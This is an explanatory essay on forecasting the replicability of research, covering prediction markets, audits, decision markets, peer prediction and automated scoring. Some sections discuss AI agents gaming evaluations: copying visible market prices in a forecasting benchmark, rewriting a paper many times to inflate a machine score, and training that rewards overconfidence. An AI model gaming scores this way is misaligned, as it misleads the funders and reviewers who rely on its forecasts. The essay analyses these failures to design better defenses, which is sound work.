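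It isn't clear that group discussion improves forecasts. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) compared groups of beginners, mostly undergraduates, with groups who had more training in research methods. They checked the forecasts against 29 replications. After discussion, the beginners' groups went from classifying 59% of claims correctly to 66%, but the experienced groups fell from 69% to 64%, which left the two about equally accurate.

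### What 37 replications can establish

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports how both teams did on the main set of 3,000 claims. There were only 37 high-powered replications to check the forecasts against. Each team turned its raw data into forecasts in several ways, so the results are a median and a range across these versions.

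| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUC, range | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Classified correctly, median | 73% | 68% |
| Classified correctly, range | 68–76% | 59–78% |

An AUC of 0.76 means that in 76% of pairs where one claim replicated and the other did not, the forecasters rated the claim that replicated higher.

The Center for Open Science reported higher success rates in its press release, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. These come from each team's best-performing version, and the release seems to have swapped the teams, because the range in the paper reaches 78% for repliCATS. Picking the best of dozens of formulas after seeing the outcomes makes a method look better than it is. Someone who had to choose a formula in advance should expect a success rate closer to the median.

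With 37 claims, 73% means 27 correct answers (95% interval about 57% to 85%), and 68% means 25 (about 51% to 80%). If about half of the claims replicated, the interval around an AUC of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. So 37 replications are enough to conclude that the forecasters did better than guessing, but far too few to tell which team was better. If each team forecast a different set of claims, reliably distinguishing 73% from 68% would take about 1,300 claims per team. Thirty-seven outcomes are also too few to show whether the forecasts work equally well in every field, or whether 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The other 2,963 forecasts could be better or worse than the ones that Mody and colleagues checked.

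### Comparing forecasters with the p-value

Anyone can look up the original paper's p-value for free, so a market should predict better than the p-value does to justify its cost. Gordon and colleagues divided their 103 findings at a p-value of 0.005. Findings at or below it replicated 74% of the time, and those above it 28% of the time. These figures imply that a rule predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have classified 75 findings correctly, as many as the markets did. Market prices still correlated more strongly with the outcomes than the rule did (0.58 against 0.46), because a price can express degrees of confidence.

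The rule's accuracy varies. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) applied the same threshold to 41 studies from the first market. The rule was right for 18 of 22 in the first batch, but only 8 of 19 in the second.

Marcoci and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. For the COVID-19 claims, Replication Markets set the starting price of each contract from the original p-value and then let people trade. The starting prices classified 76% of the 29 claims correctly and the final prices 69%. A difference of two claims doesn't show that trading did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

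Forecasters seem to do worse when they have no original p-value. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a project in which 39 participants forecast 22 new hypothesis tests in another DARPA program, and it found little evidence that they could predict the results. Marcoci and colleagues report that its market and its survey were each right half of the time. They also describe an experiment in which 233 laypeople and first-year students classified 59% of studies correctly from a description alone and 67% when they also saw how strong the statistical evidence was. Both results suggest that much of the forecasters' skill comes from reading the statistics, although the hypothesis tests also differed from ordinary replications in other ways.

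Markets and p-values may still be worth combining. Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, wrote that a simple p-value model does nearly as well as markets but makes different predictions, and thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible. Starting the market price at the p-value forecast is sensible because traders then earn nothing for repeating that forecast. If the price started at 0.50, they could make money just by looking up each paper's p-value.

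Authors could exploit the rule too. If a p-value below 0.005 led to a high market price, and a high price brought prestige, an author could keep trying analyses until one passed the threshold. The p-value would then predict replication less well than it did in the studies above, whose authors had no such market incentive.

### Inside knowledge

A trader who already knows that a replication failed can spend 100 points on "no" contracts at a starting price of 0.50 and receive about 158 points when the market settles. Chandrashekar and colleagues screened for such traders by asking people who signed up whether they belonged to the replication team or had inside information, which works only if people answer truthfully. They excluded one team member.

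Hanson thought trading on private results was good. In one of his stories, a laboratory spends about $300,000 to measure the mass of a subatomic particle and keeps the result secret while it bets against the current market estimate. It then publishes the result and sells its bets after the price moves. The $400,000 it gains from trading pays for the research, and the public learns the result.

That argument works when the aim is to answer one question, but not when it is to find out whether forecasters can judge claims that nobody will test. Insiders can know the results only for claims that someone has tested, and the organizers measure accuracy on those same claims. Insider trading would therefore make the market look accurate on the 37 tested claims without improving the other 2,963 prices. A member of the replication team who held "no" contracts would also have a reason to do the study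 badly.

### Moving the price of one's own paper

An author may care more about a high market price for their own study than about keeping their points. With b at 100, an author who spends all 100 starting points can raise that price from 0.50 to 0.75. Spending another 100 points from a second account raises it to about 0.88.

Hanson answers that manipulators attract informed traders, who can profit by betting against them. He imagined a food company that bets heavily against evidence that its peanut butter is deadly. Its employees know it is bluffing and can make easy money by betting anonymously on the other side, and investors follow once word gets out. In the example with the author, a trader who still thinks the chance is 50% can expect to gain about 21 points by pushing the price back down from 0.75.

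Experiments partly support this argument. Colin Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly, but other bettors did not follow to any significant extent. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, paid some traders in a laboratory to push the price up. Prices remained as accurate as before, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they would trade. But Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, made random trades in 817 online markets and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, although it had partly faded. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to move.

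None of these experiments used a market on replications, where the conditions for correcting a manipulated price are often poor. To correct it, someone has to notice the price, know enough about the study to disagree, and have points left. The markets of Chandrashekar and colleagues averaged between 40 and 48 traders per study. Replication Markets opened about 300 markets in each round, and most claims went untested, so a trader who corrected a price would usually never be paid. An author with one paper to promote has a much stronger reason than anyone else to watch that paper's price.

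### Copying the price

An agent can also look like a good forecaster by repeating the market price. The forum post *the copier line* examines a public test in which AI models forecast real events, including questions where they can see a market price. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Copying would have been a strong strategy, since 442 of the 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

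Copying the market price earns nothing in a market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. But it can earn a good score when forecasts are scored separately, as in a survey or benchmark. Organizers can prevent this by collecting forecasts before showing any prices, as Replication Markets did with its surveys, or by rewarding only improvement over the price. Otherwise, a thousand agents can submit nearly identical forecasts and all appear skilled, even if only the traders who set the price knew anything about the studies.

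## How can forecasters be paid when only a few claims are ever replicated?

SCORE collected forecasts on far more claims than anyone could test. While the program was running, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Replication Markets* that two teams were rating more than 6,000 claims. They expected about 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing data, or at most one for every 24 claims, and each result would take about a year. They worried that traders would guess which studies the program would test, work hard on those and neglect the rest. In the first round, 218 traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim.

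### Paying more when checks are rare

One solution is random auditing. The organizer chooses which claims to replicate by lottery, giving every claim a known chance q of selection, and multiplies the payoffs on the selected claims by 1/q. A fixed chance of a check doesn't change which report is best for the forecaster, but it lowers the expected reward. Multiplying by 1/q raises that reward to what the forecaster would expect if the organizer tested every claim.

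Suppose q is 5%, which makes the multiplier 20. A forecast that would have earned 1 point now has a 5% chance of earning 20 points and otherwise earns nothing. The average is still 1 point, but the standard deviation is √((1 − q)/q) = √19, or about 4.4 points. Someone who forecasts 20 claims has a 36% chance that the lottery picks none of them. Someone who forecasts 300 expects 300 points with a standard deviation of about 75.

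The multiplier has to be based on each claim's own chance of being tested. Some of SCORE's claims had almost no chance because they were impractical to replicate. Suppose half of the claims are too expensive to test and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is 5%, so the organizer might multiply every payoff by 20. A forecast that scores 1 point before multiplying would then be worth 2 points on average for the affordable claims and nothing for the others. Forecasters who can tell the two groups apart will ignore the expensive claims, and no multiplier can fix that because those claims will never be tested.

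### Letting prices choose the tests

A funder who can afford only a few replications might prefer to test the claims that look doubtful. In a decision market, prices influence which claims the funder tests, so traders have a new reason to move prices.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert bets honestly, the manager hires B and cancels all bets on A, so the expert earns nothing for knowing more about A. The expert does better by driving B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A. The manager then cancels all bets on B, so the dishonest bets cost the expert nothing.

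The same thing can happen if a funder always tests the claim with the lowest price. Suppose claim A trades at 0.40 and claim B at 0.50, in markets with the settings described earlier. A trader agrees with A's price but is 90% sure that B will replicate. If the trader bets honestly, B's price rises, and the funder tests A and refunds the bets on B. But just before the market closes, the trader can buy B until its price reaches 0.60 and A until its price reaches 0.61, using 94 of their 100 points. The funder then tests B and refunds the 62 points spent on A, and the trader makes an average profit of about 20 points. Both final prices are wrong, and the funder has tested the claim that was more likely to replicate.

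Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of selection. If two experts disagree only about a claim that the funder will never test, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make each expert's own belief the single best report. If every claim might be tested, the funder can divide each claim's score by its chance of being tested. A trader then gains nothing on average by changing which claims the funder tests.

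This protection exposes the organizer to larger losses when a study is less likely to be tested. With these market settings, the organizer can lose up to 100 points on a study that is certain to be tested, 2,000 points on one with a 5% chance and 10,000 on one with a 1% chance. The proof covers only one trade at a time, so a trader might still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later. It also assumes that traders don't care which option wins, but an author who wants to avoid a replication could buy contracts on their own paper to keep it out of the lowest-priced group.

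Liu and colleagues report that SCORE selected claims to test by drawing a stratified random sample, meaning a random sample from each of several groups of claims. The selection did not depend on the claims' prices.

### A decision market on 41 experiments

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried the idea on 41 social science experiments that had been run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and published in the journal *PNAS* from 2015 to 2018. In November 2021, 162 researchers traded for two weeks, each starting with 100 tokens worth $50. They knew in advance that the organizers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17.

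A correct share paid 1 token for a study in the top or bottom 12. Two of the middle 17 studies were selected at random, so each had a 2 in 17 chance of selection. A correct share in one of those two paid 17/2, or 8.5, tokens, which made the average payoff the same wherever a study ended up.

| Group | Average forecast | Replicated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) | 52–98% |
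| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) | 10–65% |
| 2 random studies | – | 0 of 2 | – |

The prices separated the two groups about as well as the traders expected. But with 12 studies in each group, the p-value for the difference was 0.036, which Holzmeister and colleagues call only suggestive because they had set a threshold of 0.005. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51. The researchers had expected about 0.67, since extreme prices should be easier to get right than those near the middle.

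The result also depends on what counts as a replication. Traders were forecasting whether a replication would find a significant effect in the original direction. Under the prediction-interval criterion described earlier, which is easier to pass when the original study was small, 6 of the top 12 and 9 of the bottom 12 succeeded.

The two randomly chosen studies show how noisy payments of this kind can be. To estimate the replication rate for all 41 studies, we have to count each of these two 8.5 times. Both failed, so the estimate is 14/41, or 34%. It would have been 55% if one had succeeded and 76% if both had. Traders holding shares in the middle group faced the same randomness in their payments.

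The organizers did not also run an ordinary prediction market on these studies, so we can't tell whether the lottery changed how people traded. A trader who disliked risk had some reason to push a study toward the top or bottom group, where the payoff was certain to arrive.

### Spot checks and peer comparison

A similar problem arises when students grade one another's essays and a teaching assistant can check only a few of the grades. The teacher must decide how to reward students for the grades that aren't checked. The teacher can give everyone the same reward for those, or reward students whose grades agree, which is the simplest form of peer prediction.

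*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that using agreement between graders as extra information can make things worse. Students can agree without reading the essays, for instance by all grading on grammar. Suppose the effort of grading carefully is equivalent to losing 1 point, and a checked grade earns 10 points if it matches the teaching assistant's, which is always right. A careful student matches 80% of the time, and a student who looks only at grammar matches 50% of the time.

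1. If unchecked grades earn a fixed reward, careful grading gains 3 points whenever there is a check. It is worth the effort if the assistant checks at least a third of the grades.

2. If unchecked grades earn 10 points for matching another student, and everyone else grades on grammar, a careful student matches the others only half the time. Careful grading still gains 3 points when there is a check, but now loses 5 when there isn't. It is worth the effort only if the assistant checks at least 75% of the grades.

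Even if all the students could switch to careful grading together, they would benefit only if the assistant checked about 68% of the grades. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, adding peer prediction to spot checks requires at least as much checking as a fixed reward does. This holds for every peer-prediction method they examined that needs no advance knowledge of how the graders' information is distributed. They assume that rewards cost nothing, as with grades or points, so the result might not hold for a funder who pays in money.

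An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that people on Mechanical Turk answered truthfully more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments.

In replication forecasting, the original p-value would be the equivalent of grammar, since forecasters who all relied on it would agree closely. This would do less harm than in the grammar example because the p-value helps predict the outcome, but an agreement bonus would still discourage a forecaster from reporting a flaw that others had missed.

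In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, one of several replies to Gao and colleagues, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) accept the criticism and change what people are asked. For example, Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people think it is Florida. Someone who knows the right answer usually also knows that others will say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck ask people for their own answer and for what less informed people would answer, and pay more for the information that is harder to get. This works only if the experts can predict other people's mistakes and the organizer knows which kinds of information are better or can learn this from many tasks.

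Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, object to relying on rare checks alone. They compare such checks to ticket inspections on public transport, where the fine has to be very high if inspectors seldom come. Their method checks a few workers against known answers and then uses those workers to assess others. Suppose yes and no are equally common and a checked worker is right 90% of the time. If a second worker agrees with the first on 74% of tasks, the second must be right 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). But this calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. If both forecasters trust the same misleading p-values, they will agree more often and the method will overestimate the second one's accuracy.

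Organizers can also reduce the number of checks they need by choosing which reports to check more often. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) let the chance of a check depend on the grade a student reports. In their example, 80% of assignments are good, graders are right 90% of the time, and students earn a reward only if a check confirms their grade. A lazy student would call everything good. If all reports are equally likely to be checked, the teaching assistant has to grade half of the assignments to prevent this. Their formula gives a "good" report about a 10% chance of a check and a "bad" report about 29%, so a student who always reports "good" is seldom checked and earns few rewards. With three students per assignment, the share of assignments the teaching assistant has to grade falls from 50% to 18%. This advantage disappears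 when both grades are equally common, so the method would be of little use for SCORE, where about half of the papers replicated.

It is hard to say overall whether checks or peer comparison work better. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had compared them using at least three measures, sometimes with contradictory results. They propose a common measure that expresses the effectiveness of a peer-prediction method in terms of spot checks.

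### Waiting and risk

Traders in the experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues finished in November 2021, but nobody was paid until the last replication ended in October 2023. Someone who values a dollar paid in one year at 80 cents today would value a dollar paid in two years at 64 cents. If all the payments arrive at the same time, this discounting doesn't change which forecast is best, but it reduces the reward for working on it. SCORE's Replication Markets team awarded monthly prizes based on surrogate scores, which estimate accuracy from the forecasts themselves. Liu and colleagues say that participation rose after the prizes began.

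Risk is a more serious problem because it can change the forecasts. As Lehmann notes, proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only for people who care about the average payoff and not about how much it varies. A forecaster whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment finds four times the money only twice as good. This forecaster would value a 5% chance of 20 points, which averages 1 point, the same as a certain 0.05 points. If the payment on a single claim is based on 1 minus the Brier score, the same forecaster does best to report about 65% when they believe the chance is 70%, because this makes the two possible payments more similar.

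Spreading the risk over many claims mostly solves the first problem. If the same person could earn 1 point on average from each of 300 independently audited claims, the total would be worth about as much to them as 295 certain points. The organizer can also offer a fixed prize and let accuracy determine the chance of winning it. For example, the organizer can draw one tested claim and set the chance at 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score on that claim. Anyone who wants the prize then does best to report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

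### How to exploit an audit

An optimizing agent can try to work out which claims the organizer will test. If the organizer draws the lottery before forecasting ends, someone may leak the list. Drawing it afterward prevents such a leak, but the agent may still know that a short online survey is easier to repeat than a ten-year study of families. Reusing test questions is also risky. Goel and Faltings cite evidence that workers can easily share which tasks have known answers.

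An agent can also influence which claims are audited. It might persuade a replication team that some studies are impractical to repeat, or offer data and materials only for the claims it has forecast well. The true chance that a claim is audited then differs from the chance used in the payment formula.

Forecasters can also exploit large multipliers when they can lose more than they can pay. Suppose that, before the multiplier, a forecaster who reports probability p earns 100 × log₂(2p) points if the claim replicates. If it fails, the forecaster earns 100 × log₂(2(1 − p)) points, which is a loss if p is above 0.5. The forecaster believes the claim has a 90% chance of replicating, and the organizer tests 5% of claims and multiplies scores by 20.

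| Report | Loss if tested and failed | Average score if losses are paid in full | Average score if losses stop at 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 4,644 | 53 | 71 |
| 99% | 11,288 | 32 | 84 |

A forecaster does best by reporting honestly when all gains and losses are paid in full. If the forecaster can quit after losing 1,000 points, exaggerating is more profitable, because it increases the gains and the organizer covers the extra losses. Someone could open many accounts, exaggerate on all of them and abandon the ones that lose. Holzmeister and colleagues avoided this by making traders pay for their shares when they bought them, so nobody could owe more than they had already paid.

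### When the forecaster is an AI system

Risk matters much less when a developer uses audited claims to train an AI system, because the developer can average the scores over many cases. With a 5% audit, the standard deviation of a 1-point payoff is 4.4 for one claim, 0.44 for the average of 100 independent claims and 0.044 for the average of 10,000. If every claim has the same chance of being tested, the developer can drop the multiplier and train on the tested claims alone. If the chances differ, the multipliers are necessary, and a few claims that were unlikely to be tested can dominate the average.

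But replications remain expensive. Auditing 5% of 10,000 claims takes 500 replications, nearly twice the number of claims SCORE tested. At SCORE's limit of $10,000 for a study with new participants, 500 replications could cost up to $5 million. The developer would also have to wait for the results, and by then a newer model might have replaced the one that made the forecasts. Training on old replications avoids the wait, but the model may already have seen the results.

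The incentive to exaggerate can also return during training. A developer may cap large penalties so that one bad forecast doesn't disrupt the model. As in the table above, a capped loss can make a report of 99% score better than an honest 90%. Training would then push the model toward overconfidence, even though no money is at stake.

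## Can software predict which claims will replicate?

If software could read a paper and estimate its chance of replicating, it could score thousands of claims in the time a panel of experts needs for one. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA program manager who proposed SCORE, wanted a credit score for science that would show officials which findings were solid enough to base a policy on. The need has grown since then. The Center for Open Science notes that the number of scientific publications per year rose from just under 4 million in 2000 to more than 10 million in 2024, while the number of reviewers has not kept pace.

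### SCORE's three systems

Synthetic Markets, a project led by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, replaced human traders with bots. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes how a prototype worked.

1. A program extracts 41 features from a paper and its database records. Seven are statistical, such as the p-value and the sample size. The others describe the paper's citations, authors, journal, funding and subject.

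2. Each bot receives some cash and trades only on papers whose features fall within its own range, which changes with the price. Some bots buy only "will replicate" contracts and others buy only "will not replicate" contracts. Prices follow the logarithmic rule described earlier.

3. During training, the bots trade on papers that someone has already tried to replicate. The program deletes bots that make no profit, keeps the profitable ones and adds altered copies of them. It repeats this for 50 generations.

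4. When the market for a new paper closes, the price of a "will replicate" contract becomes the paper's score.

In a test on 192 papers from earlier replication projects, the prototype scored only 68, and it was right on 89% of those. The other 124 were too unlike the training papers for the bots to trade. Combining the prototype's predictions for the 68 with coin tosses for the other 124 would give an overall accuracy of about 64%.

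MACROSCORE's developers at the University of Southern California built a knowledge graph, a database that links each paper to its authors and the papers it cites. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs*, added details from the papers themselves, such as sample sizes and effect sizes. Cohen, in *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science*, reports that the graph used data from more than 250 million papers, and that combining both kinds of information worked much better than either alone.

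A+ examined the structure of a paper's argument. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a forerunner built with the company Two Six Labs. It divides a PDF into sections and finds details such as the sample size and the number of participants the researchers excluded. It also measures how readable, subjective and positive the writing is. It then links each study in the paper to its own statistical tests, so a small sample in one experiment need not count against another.

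This forerunner classified 10 of 11 test papers correctly. Predicting that every paper would fail to replicate would have been right for 7. For that test, the forerunner used only the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size, so the result doesn't show whether the rest of the analysis helps.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the three finished systems were modestly calibrated to the distribution of human judgments but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Suppose experts give half of the claims a 70% chance of replicating and the other half 40%. Software that assigned 70% to a random half of the claims and 40% to the rest would match the experts' distribution perfectly without using any information about the claims. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told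 The New York Times that the software was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to be much more accurate to be used on its own.

### Why earlier studies looked better

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 131 replications in psychology and economics. It correctly classified 70% of the papers left out of training, with an AUC of 0.77. They also registered predictions for the 21 replications of *Nature* and *Science* studies before anyone ran them, and 15 were correct. But 13 of the studies replicated, so always predicting success would have done almost as well. The prediction market was right about 18.

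The most useful features were the original study's p-value, effect size and power, which largely express the same information. Another useful feature was whether the finding was an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings.

Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 replicated psychology studies and reported an AUC of 0.74. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries in the data, so the same paper could appear in both the training and test sets. Their first attempt to rebuild the model had an AUC of 0.68. After they removed the duplicates and tuned the model, the AUC rose to 0.76, so the duplicates don't explain the model's performance. But the model's scores also correlated with stylistic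 features such as the number of nouns.

SCORE's systems may have done worse because their developers designed them to predict expert judgments, which are sometimes wrong, whereas the earlier models learned from replication results. The claims were different too. The earlier models were trained and tested mostly on psychology experiments, with some from economics, while SCORE's claims came from 62 journals and included analyses of government statistics. The most impressive early figures also came from just 11 papers, or from only the third of papers on which the bots traded.

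### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

A public contest provides some evidence on these explanations. The Center for Open Science announced it in 2025 in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Launched*, with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity. Teams started with about 300 replication results for training. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and only the best set counted.

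For the first two rounds, the organizers took the test claims from SCORE, whose replication results were still unpublished. Teams received the text of each claim and, when available, its effect size and p-value, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025).

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions due | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
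| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | – | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |
| Gap between the two fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, every team beat random numbers, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. These teams had trained on real replication results, so training on expert judgments can't be the only reason SCORE's systems failed. Patterns from the older replication projects may not have carried over to SCORE's claims.

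Before round 2, the organizers released the round 1 results for training. Every team's best model then beat 0.25. A preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 55% of the time in round 2. The improvement supports the idea that models need training data similar to the claims they are tested on. But seven of the teams were new, and the returning teams may have improved their methods.

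To see what changed between rounds, it helps to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate, and peaks at 0.25 when half of them do. Resolution is higher when claims with different scores replicate at different rates. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual replication rates, so claims rated at 70% add nothing to it if 70% of them replicate.

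Suppose a model sorts claims into three groups that replicate at the round 2 rates: 33% for the bottom fifth, 78% for the top fifth and about 55% for the rest. Uncertainty is 0.247 and resolution is 0.020. If the model's forecasts match these rates, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.227. If it instead forecasts 3% for the bottom fifth and 97% for the top, it ranks the claims equally well, but its calibration error is 0.025 and its Brier score is 0.252, worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

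With the round 3 rates, the same calculation gives a score of 0.238 at best. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research.

Calibration seems to have been the larger problem in round 3, because the claims that models rated most highly replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. That can't be the whole explanation, since overestimating every claim by 8 percentage points would add only 0.006 to the score. The claims also came from a different project, on health behavior. There were only 41 of them, so each team's top fifth contained about eight claims, and luck could account for much of the difference between teams.

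In round 1, the organizers compared the teams' forecasts with constant and random ones, but not with a rule based on the original p-value. Such a rule classified 73% of findings correctly in the earlier market data. Since the teams received the p-values, beating a score of 0.25 doesn't show that a model found any useful information beyond the p-value.

According to the preprint, the best round 2 models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The Center planned a fuller analysis for the fall of 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated predictions.

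Teams could use language models, but the Center's summaries don't give separate results for them. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used language models for a different task, reanalyzing data from 180 published studies, and compared the results with the original findings. They propose this as a way to screen research for reproducibility.

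### Bots and people in one market

Human forecasters did better than software in SCORE, so combining the two might help. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people and bots trade in the same markets. They trained the bots on 402 replications and tested them on 30 other claims from SCORE, five from each of six fields. In April 2023, 97 researchers took part in 12-hour markets. Each person had $25 to trade per market, and each bot had $500.

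For comparison, the researchers also ran markets with bots alone on all 30 claims and people alone on 15. The bots-only market predicted that every claim would replicate, with prices between 0.61 and 0.76, and 17 did. The figures that follow come from the published prices and treat a price above 0.50 as a prediction of success.

| | Bots only | Bots and people | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 30 claims | 17 | 16 | – |
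| Brier score, all 30 claims | 0.249 | 0.246 | – |
| Correct, the 15 claims with all three markets | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Brier score, the same 15 claims | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

The figures don't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that the mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the others. A constant forecast of 57%, the share of the 30 claims that replicated, would also have scored 0.246, although nobody knew that share in advance. On the 15 claims that people also traded without the bots, they did slightly better alone, but 15 claims are too few to establish a difference.

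A review on PREreview, written by a research club with help from AI models, points out that a market that always predicts success behaves like a constant forecast. This is true if we look only at the yes/no predictions. The order of the bots' prices may still contain some information, since it gives an AUC of 0.62. But with 30 claims, the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.82, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

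### How to raise a machine score

In these tests, the researchers whose papers were scored had nothing to gain from a high score. That would change if a journal or funder started to use the scores. Altmejd and colleagues suggest, for example, that an editor could require a replication before publication whenever the predicted chance of success is below 70%.

An author whose paper scores 55% could run a larger study, which would make the finding more reliable. It would be easier to change the features the software uses, for instance by searching for a lower p-value. If 40 people each answered 50 questions, the author could also report 2,000 observations instead of 40 participants. Wording and length can also affect the score. Altmejd and colleagues found that longer papers replicated less often, and they warn that authors could shorten their papers to raise the score without improving the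 science.

Brian Uzzi, who worked on the text model with Youyou, suggested that scientists run their own drafts through the algorithm. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *An existential crisis for science*, he says that a bad answer is "a clue that something's not right". An honest author might find a real mistake this way, but an AI agent with the same access could write a thousand versions of the paper and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose that rewording changes the score at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 1,000 versions would score about 16 points above the average, enough to raise this paper's score from 55% to 71% with no change to the finding.

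A predictor can also score well even if nobody has altered a paper, for example by learning the base rate, the overall share of claims that replicate. In a field where 20% of claims replicated, a constant forecast of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.16, well below the target of 0.20. This forecast is well calibrated but useless for choosing between two papers. Organizers can avoid rewarding it by comparing models with a constant forecast at the base rate instead of at 50%.

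A language model may also reproduce the result of a replication from its training data. The Center for Open Science guarded against this by using unpublished results in the first two rounds. This works only until the results are published. According to the PREreview review, SCORE's outcomes are now public, so nobody can repeat the hybrid market experiment on the same claims under the original conditions.

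Testing a model on unpublished results does not protect against authors who alter their papers. The model could do well on hundreds of papers written before it existed and then fail on papers written to get a high score from it.

### Defenses

Even if the operator of a scoring system keeps the model secret, authors can learn what it rewards by submitting different versions of a paper and comparing the scores. Limiting each paper to one submission slows this down, but authors can still practice on a similar model. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors such as the duplicates in the text model. The Center for Open Science requires teams in its contest to publish a description of their methods.

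Another option is to drop features that are easy to change, such as length and wording. Altmejd and colleagues found that a model using only the original effect size and p-value was less accurate than their full model. Using such a model would also give authors even more reason to search for a low p-value. Citation counts and authors' past records are harder to change quickly, but relying on them would penalize newcomers with sound results.

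Reviewers could instead check the features by recalculating the p-value from the original data, following the authors' preregistered plan. But they would need the data, which SCORE's researchers could rarely get from authors. Even if the p-value was correct, reviewers wouldn't know how many other studies the authors ran and left unpublished.

Software can leave a paper unscored if the paper is unlike anything in the training data, as the Synthetic Markets prototype did. This prevents some bad guesses. But if an unscored paper carries no penalty, an author who expects a low score has a reason to make the paper unusual.

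The most direct defense is to keep replicating a random sample of the scored claims and to retrain the model on the results. If authors have started shortening their papers to raise their scores, the new data will show that short papers no longer replicate more often. However, this defense is slow, because a replication takes about a year and an agent can rewrite a paper in minutes.

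## Can a later meta-analysis serve as the answer?

Replications are slow and expensive, but on many questions other researchers keep publishing their own studies, and a meta-analysis combines the results into one estimate. A scorer can resolve forecasts against that estimate without running an experiment. Because the estimate is an effect size with an interval around it, the scorer can use squared error instead of a pass/fail test. Analysts can also update the estimate as new studies appear.

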